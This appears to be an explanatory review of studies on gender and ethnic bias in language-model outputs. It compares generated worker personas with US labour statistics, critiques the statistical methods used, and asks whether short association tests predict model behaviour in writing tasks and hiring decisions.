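A model can get the gender split of a job roughly right while greatly overstating how common the job is, so comparing gender splits with labour statistics can't detect this error. In GPT-2's completions, 11% of women were nurses, compared with about 4% in reality. If the completions overstated the share of men who are nurses by the same factor, that factor would cancel in Bayes' rule, and the female share of nurses would be correct.

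The narrow range of jobs also depended on the prompt containing the word "woman". When the prompt contained only a first name, the most common jobs were nearly the same for women and men, with writer, consultant and journalist near the top.

### Four chat models and the US workforce

*Generating the Modal Worker*, presented at a conference in June 2026, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for a profile of a worker "in the United States" in each of 41 occupations. Each profile had seven fields, including gender and ethnicity. Because the prompts gave the occupation and the models supplied the demographics, the researchers could compare the results with BLS figures for 2023 without converting them.

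The abstract gives the total as over 1.5 million personas, but three models with 10,000 personas per occupation and one with 1,000 come to 1.27 million. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers discarded under 1% of responses, too few to account for it. The difference shouldn't affect the shares, because the researchers calculated them separately for each model and occupation.

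To measure concentration, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the groups, and *p* is each group's share. For two genders, H is 1 when the split is equal and 0 when everyone has the same gender. The last column below gives the split whose entropy equals each average.

| Source | Mean gender entropy | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | 0.66 | 83 to 17 |
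| Gemini 2.5 | 0.45 | 91 to 9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | 95 to 5 |
| Mistral-medium | 0.15 | 98 to 2 |

DeepSeek falls between GPT-4 and Mistral. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every persona the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender and Gemini 89%.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the model's output was the minority in the workforce. In 20 of these, the workforce was mostly male and the output mostly female. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs in each of the four models' output. Gemini had the most such reversals, with ten, including software developers (women are 20% of the workforce and 85% of the output) and engineers (15% and 78%).

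#### Shift and slope

A regression across the 41 occupations separates a general tilt towards one gender from an exaggeration of existing differences:

log [ m / (1 − m) ] = α + β × (w − median of w)

Here *m* is a group's share in the model's output and *w* is its share in the workforce. The intercept α gives the model's share at the median occupation, where women are about 36% of workers. The difference between that share and 36% is the shift. The slope β measures how fast the model's share rises with the workforce share. With all four models pooled, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26, which gives the following curve.

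| Women in the workforce | Women in the output, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 99% |

The curve is much steeper than the workforce figures would produce, so jobs with a moderate skew in the workforce become nearly all male or all female in the completions. At the median occupation, the pooled curve is 6.1 points below the workforce share, which suggests a slight tilt towards men. But the paper finds a tilt towards women for three of the four models, and their separate shifts average +4.8 points.

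The sign seems to depend on the type of regression. The paper's main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to unusual occupations. The last column is derived from the intercepts of an ordinary regression, which are in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Shift in the robust fit | Shift in the ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | +10.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 points | +1.4 points |
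| Mistral-medium | +6.9 points | +10.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |

In the ordinary fit, all four models lean towards women, though Gemini's lean is close to zero. The pooled −6.1 is therefore poor evidence of a tilt towards men. The evidence for a tilt towards women is also weak, because none of the four shifts differs significantly from zero by the ordinary fit's standard errors, although GPT-4's is very close to significance.

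The paper nevertheless marks every shift as highly significant. The robust fit's standard errors are 13 to 50 times smaller than the ordinary ones, and the robust errors are largest for DeepSeek, which has a tenth as many personas per occupation. This suggests that the robust fit was computed with each persona as a separate data point, although the study covers only 41 occupations. The concentration on one gender doesn't depend on these standard errors.

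#### Ethnicity

Averaged over models and occupations, the White share was 31 percentage points below the BLS figure and the Black share 9 points below, while the Hispanic share was 17 points above and the Asian share 12 points above. Fewer than 1% of personas had more than one ethnic label, so the models' shares add up to about 100%. Since the four differences add up to −11 points, the BLS shares for the same jobs must add up to about 111%.

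With single labels, the models' shares had to total about 11 points less than the labour statistics, whatever the models wrote. Nearly all of the overlap consists of people who are both White and Hispanic, so most of those points are probably part of the White shortfall, which leaves a gap of around 20 points. The paper's appendix explains that the overlap mostly reflects Hispanic workers who also report a race, yet the paper describes the lack of multiple labels as a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity.

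The overlap hardly affects the result for Black workers. Only 3% of Hispanic people in the 2011 data were Black, so the overlap would explain less than 1 of the 9 points. At the median occupation, all four models had a Black share close to zero, about 11 points below the workforce's. GPT-4's exceptions included security guards and bus drivers.

At the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek produced a slightly smaller share of Asian workers than the workforce has, but a few occupations pulled the average up. For example, the Asian share was 87 percentage points above the BLS figure for Mistral's biologists and 82 points above it for DeepSeek's librarians. Across the four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points above the BLS figure.

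Two distributions can have similar entropy but very different group shares, so entropy has to be read alongside the shares. Gemini's mean entropy for ethnicity was 1.26, almost the same as the 1.32 in the labour statistics, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. (The maximum for four groups is 2.) But Gemini also had the largest White shortfall at the median occupation, at 44 points, and 99.9% of the housekeepers it generated were Hispanic.

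### From a male skew to a female one

In OpenAI's 2020 test, GPT-3 leaned male for 83% of occupations. *Stereotype and Skew* (2021) likewise reports that most of the language models it covers favoured male pronouns. By 2024, studies were finding that chat models leaned female for many jobs.

In *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024) had four models write 100 stories for each of 20 professions. Men are 80% of US software engineers, but they were 1% of the software engineers in Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories and none of those in Claude 3 Opus's. Most of the models also greatly overrepresented women among lawyers, chief executives and police officers. Men were overrepresented in manual jobs. For example, Claude 3 Opus made every butcher and farmer a man, while men hold 72% to 73% of those jobs in the workforce. The prompt asked for an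 "inspiring" story, which may have favoured women who succeed in male-dominated professions.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) used 7,950 stories from each of ten models. Typically, between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters were women. The median male share across occupations was below 20% for every model, compared with 47.3% in the BLS data.

The change in direction coincides with a change in method. The GPT-3 test compared the probabilities of words like "man" and "woman" in a base model, while the later studies counted characters in stories written by chat models. The prompts could therefore explain some of the reversal. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the later studies were run by different teams, using different prompts and models from different developers, and the gaps are very large.

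A model can skew towards women overall and still show strong gender differences between occupations. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) measures those differences in 10,000 personas from each of 12 models, without using labour statistics. Its score is a rescaled Cramér's V, which is 0 when every occupation has the same gender mix, even if that mix is 90% women. Scores above 0.66 count as high and scores above 1 as very high. The score for gender and occupation fell from 0.995 for GPT-3.5 to 0.803 for GPT-4, then rose to 0.939 for GPT-4o, 0.998 for GPT-4.1 and 1.066 for GPT-5. Each response was a list of 20 "diverse" profiles, so separate requests for single profiles may give different scores.

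The female skew isn't universal in 2026 either. Kazemi and colleagues found mostly male protagonists in scripts and podcasts, especially in languages other than English. Image generators still over-represent men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, although they make up 48% of scientists in the BLS data.

The newest comparison of a text model with labour statistics is Gadhia and colleagues' October 2026 study of OLMo 3, which uses BLS figures for 2025. The 7-billion-parameter base model already produced a higher female share than the workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so post-training can't be the only source of the female skew. In the 15 occupations they studied in detail, the gap grew with each stage of post-training, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

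No comparable audit seems to exist yet for the commercial models of late 2026. Such studies take long enough that companies can withdraw a model before the results are published. This happened to some of the model versions covered in *Generating the Modal Worker*, so nobody can repeat those measurements with a different prompt.

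## Whether the estimates predict behaviour in realistic tasks

Few people ask a chatbot to finish the sentence "The nurse said that". Researchers who use such prompts assume the results carry over to the stories, profiles and advice that people actually request. A short test would be useful if it could identify the less biased of two models, or the jobs in which a model's gender skew is largest. A stronger claim is that a model that writes most engineers as men will also disadvantage women who apply for engineering jobs.

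### A short test and three writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared a short test with three longer writing tasks. The short test gives the model the words "[occupation] is" and adds up the next-word probabilities of 11 male words, such as "he" and "boy", and 11 female ones. It then rescales the two totals to add up to one. Women hold most of the jobs in 20 of the 40 occupations, and men do in the other 20. The longer tasks ask for the following texts:

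- A bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, with up to 1,000 tokens.
- A user persona, which is a sketch of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product. The prompt lists gender among the details to include, and the limit is 150 tokens.
- A paragraph about a worker for people learning English, with a name, many pronouns and up to 100 tokens.

The researchers sampled 30 or 64 texts per occupation, depending on the model. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns and counted each remaining text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. All three tasks also sample completions of occupation prompts, so the study mainly tests whether a next-token measurement predicts sampled counts.

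Each setting has three scores. For *O* occupations, with p_m and p_f as the male and female shares in each,

neutrality = (1/O) × Σ | p_m − p_f |

skew = (1/O) × Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) × Σ (p_s − p_a)

Here p_s is the share of the gender that holds most of the jobs in the occupation, and p_a is the share of the other gender. Despite its name, the neutrality score is highest for the least neutral model. It equals twice the average total variation distance from equal shares. Three invented models show how the scores differ.

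| Model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every worker a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gives every worker the occupation's majority gender | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives each gender half of every occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison covers three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all now several years old. It leaves out GPT-4 and Mixtral, which also wrote the longer texts, because their providers did not supply the next-word probabilities needed for the short test. The table gives the rank correlation between the short test and each longer task across the seven models.

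| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and none of the nine is significant. Of the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version scored as the least biased on the short test, but it did so in only three of the nine longer-task results, the number expected by chance. Among all seven models, the one that scored as least biased on the short test was not the least biased in any of the nine longer-task results.

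### How much seven models can show

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.6, which would make the short test moderately useful, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about three times in four. The correlation of 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Random guessing would also miss the least biased of the seven models on all nine results about 25% of the time, if the results were independent, so the short test's failure to pick that model is weak evidence against it.

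The seven models come from only two families, and all nine correlations use the same models, so the study provides less evidence than nine independent results would. Lum and colleagues conclude that there is not yet evidence to justify standard benchmarks as reliable proxies. That is a fair reading, but the results don't show that the short test is useless, because detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

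The low correlations can't be due to having too few texts per model. Each skew score for a longer task is an average over about 1,200 texts or more, so its standard error is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Scores on the longer tasks also failed to predict each other. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. These figures are also imprecise because they come from nine models. But they are a more direct problem for sampled priors than the main result, because each comparison is between two sets of sampled counts.

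### Ranking jobs within one model

The short test did better at ranking occupations within a model. In an appendix, Lum and colleagues averaged results over ten wordings of the short test and ten of each longer task for the three Llama 2 models. Across the 40 occupations, the skew in the short test correlated with the skew in the longer tasks at 0.33 to 0.66, with an average of 0.46. All nine correlations were significant, since the threshold for 40 occupations is about 0.31. With only one wording of the short test and of each longer task, the correlations averaged 0.36, and one was only 0.05.

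In the same appendix, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.26 when one side used a single wording and the other used the average. Both matched comparisons show a relationship, and it is hard to see why mixing the two would remove it, so the figures need checking.

Even if these results hold, a positive correlation is weak evidence when the occupations were chosen to be mostly female or mostly male. The short test and the stories both put housekeepers and receptionists near the female end and carpenters near the male end, as labour statistics would predict. They differed more for jobs in the middle, such as lawyer and baker, which the short test placed closer to the male end. A stricter evaluation would measure whether the short test predicts the stories better than official workforce shares do.

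### Balanced numbers and different portrayals

Counting how often a model writes about each gender does not measure how it describes them. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, examined both in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the models for personas and biographies of workers in 63 occupations without mentioning gender, then inferred each worker's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". In the responses, women outnumbered men in most occupations, including many that men dominate in the US workforce. The female skew was larger in the two newer models than in GPT-3.5.

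To compare the descriptions, the researchers took four steps:

1. They generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each occupation and prompt, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They left out occupations in which either gender made up less than 10% of the texts.
2. They generated a second set with prompts that stated the gender, such as a request for a persona of a doctor who is a woman.
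3. In each set, they listed the words that were significantly more common for one gender, and removed pronouns. The calculation takes into account how common each word is in general English, so that words like "the" don't end up on the lists by chance.
4. They represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. They then measured how close the lists from the first set were to those from the second.

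The measure in the last step is the Chamfer distance. For each word *c* in a list *C*, it takes the distance *d* to the nearest word *t* in another list *T*, and averages the results:

CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) × Σ (over c in C) min (over t in T) d(c, t)

A list's final score is its words' average distance from the list for stated women minus their average distance from the list for stated men. If "empathy" is 0.1 from the nearest word on the stated women's list and 0.5 from the nearest on the stated men's list, it contributes −0.4 to the average. A negative score means that the list is closer to the stated women's list than to the stated men's.

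When the prompt did not state a gender, the words for women and men were each closer to those used when the prompt did state that gender, in every occupation and model tested. Words related to empathy, yoga, passion and inspiration were more common for women, and words related to sports were more common for men.

This result arises partly because, once a biography contains "she" or a woman's name, the model writes the rest much as if the prompt had asked for a woman. Generating equal numbers of women and men would not change that. If a model wrote biographies of 50 female and 50 male engineers, and mentioned mentoring for 30 of the women and 5 of the men, the gender count would be perfectly balanced despite this difference.

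The count and the portrayal can also change differently between model versions. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the share of women rose, but the descriptions became, on average, more similar to those for a stated gender. Someone looking only at the count in male-dominated jobs might have concluded that the newer model was less stereotyped.

The score measures how much the descriptions differ, not how harmful they are. Mickel and colleagues treat the link between women and yoga as a stereotype. In the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica uses the same link as an example of an association that a model should probably keep, because she expects more women than men to do yoga. The disagreement is about whether a model's text should reflect real differences between groups, and measuring word frequencies can't resolve it.

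Researchers who have sampled enough texts to count genders can usually compare the wording used for men and women with little extra work. Both genders must appear often enough for this comparison, and in the occupations most skewed toward one gender, the sample may contain no men or no women.

### Default gender and decisions

An occupation prompt leaves the gender open, so its completions can be used to estimate the prior, P(gender | occupation). A hiring prompt usually gives the applicant's name or gender, and the model has to judge the applicant. Bias in hiring is the difference between P(hire | woman, CV) and P(hire | man, CV) for the same CV. Neither the prior nor this difference determines the other, so a model that makes every engineer in its stories a man could still rate male and female applicants equally.

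Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, had 12 models write character profiles for various occupations, decide on job applications, and rank CVs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stereotype score was between 0.57 and 0.84 for the characters but between 0.00 and 0.04 in both hiring tests. The scores aren't in the same units, but the contrast is large and appears in every model.

The character scores also barely predicted which models were more stereotyped in hiring. The rank correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.11 for ranking CVs and 0.04 for deciding on applications. However, the models' hiring scores are so similar that there is almost no variation to predict. Llama 3.1 8B's characters had the most balanced gender count of the 12 models but also the highest stereotype score.

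Models often lean towards the same gender when they write about people as when they make decisions about them. Pikuliak found that the models wrote more female characters and slightly favoured women in decisions. *Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini favours women in decisions about occupations, and Mickel and colleagues found that the same model wrote mostly about women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in a Japanese context, found that five models taken together gave higher scores to candidates with female names than to equally qualified men, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

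A default towards women in stories doesn't establish who benefits in a particular decision. Mickel and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 suggested higher salaries for men, although it wrote about women more often. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* cites an earlier study in which models that had to choose the best candidate from a list of names preferred white men.

#### Tests on models from 2026

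In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and are meant to make choices inside other software. To find which gender they assume by default, he asked them whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child had written each of eight phrases that contained no gender cue. Separately, he gave them 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and changed only the person's age, race and gender.

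In decisions, five of the six models significantly favoured women over men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. When forced to choose between "girl" and "boy", only two clearly defaulted to "girl", in 85% and 82% of answers. Perplexity's model answered "girl" 47% of the time and "boy" 53%, yet it also favoured women in decisions. When "can't tell" was an option, four of the models chose it every time and the other two chose it 92% and 79% of the time, so a default measured by forcing a choice may rarely matter in use.

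Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, directly tested whether eight models' associations predicted their decisions, though for social class instead of gender. The models divided 100 points among possible schools and universities for people with different Chilean surnames, then scored identical applications for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities under those surnames. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high-status education than common ones, but the application scores barely differed.

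Across the eight models, the association and the effect on decisions had a correlation of 0.20, with a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too imprecise to rule out a strong link. The better evidence against a strong link is that the effect on decisions was negligible in five models, meaning reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those five included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the largest association, at 62 points.

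#### When associations do predict decisions

By contrast, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that results on an association test correlated with a model's later decisions. As Jessica describes it, the prompt asks a model to assign the name Julia or Ben to words such as "home", "parents", "management" and "salary". The model then writes profiles of Julia and Ben and suggests who should lead a workshop on home and who should lead one on management.

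The two tasks are nearly the same, since in both the model divides home and management between a woman and a man. GPT-4 was also less biased when the decision didn't require comparing two people. An association may therefore predict a decision best when the decision has the same form as the task used to measure the association and the prompt offers little other evidence, whereas a real application consists mostly of other evidence.

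Decision tasks can also be more stereotyped than writing tasks. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models and identity groups on seven kinds of task. When GPT-5.4 mini had to choose between two groups for a role or resource, it refused 23% of the time, but every answer it did give was stereotypical, compared with 57% of its answers in sentence completion. The researchers, from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, argue that safety training suppresses stereotypes in obvious tests and leaves them in less obvious ones. In this example, however, the more obvious test produced more stereotypical answers.

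### When the count is the outcome

Cost is a weak reason to prefer short tests to a test of decisions, although people usually defend short tests as cheap, repeatable and able to track a model over time. Abdullah X paid about $3 for the 8,256 responses in his main dataset, and the requests Havinga sent to the one commercial model he tested cost about $1 in total. Most of the expense is in designing realistic tasks and checking the answers, which researchers have to do only once for each task.

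A better argument for the estimates is that they can track changes between versions of a model. Havinga ran the phrases on two successive versions of that commercial model, Jev, and the share of "non-binary" answers fell from 66% to 47%. Software that requested the latest version would have switched to the new one automatically. Repeating a fixed set of prompts detects such changes quickly and can lead to a closer look at the tasks people use the model for, but it does not show whether the model's behaviour in those tasks has changed too.

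The case for the method is strongest when the demographic mix of the generated text matters in itself. If a publisher uses a model to write stories about nurses and doctors, the share of male nurses matters as a fact about the books, even if it predicts nothing else. The same is true when a company generates personas to test a product, because the personas affect whose needs the designers consider.

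*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages, each with a protagonist who had one fixed trait, such as a low income. GPT-5.4 made 60% of the protagonists women, while GPT-5 Mini made 60% of them men, so a count for one model can be wrong for another, even one from the same company. All 23 models also disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts, a pattern that counting non-binary characters would not reveal.

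This defence covers only the kind of text that was sampled. A publisher that measures bedtime stories has no good reason to assume the result applies to English exercises, given the near-zero correlations between those tasks. The test can also differ from the product in its system prompt, length limit or wording.

Lum and colleagues advise teachers concerned about gender balance in their materials to test the exact use they have in mind. They also suggest drawing prompts from collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, because their three tasks are only plausible imitations of what people ask.
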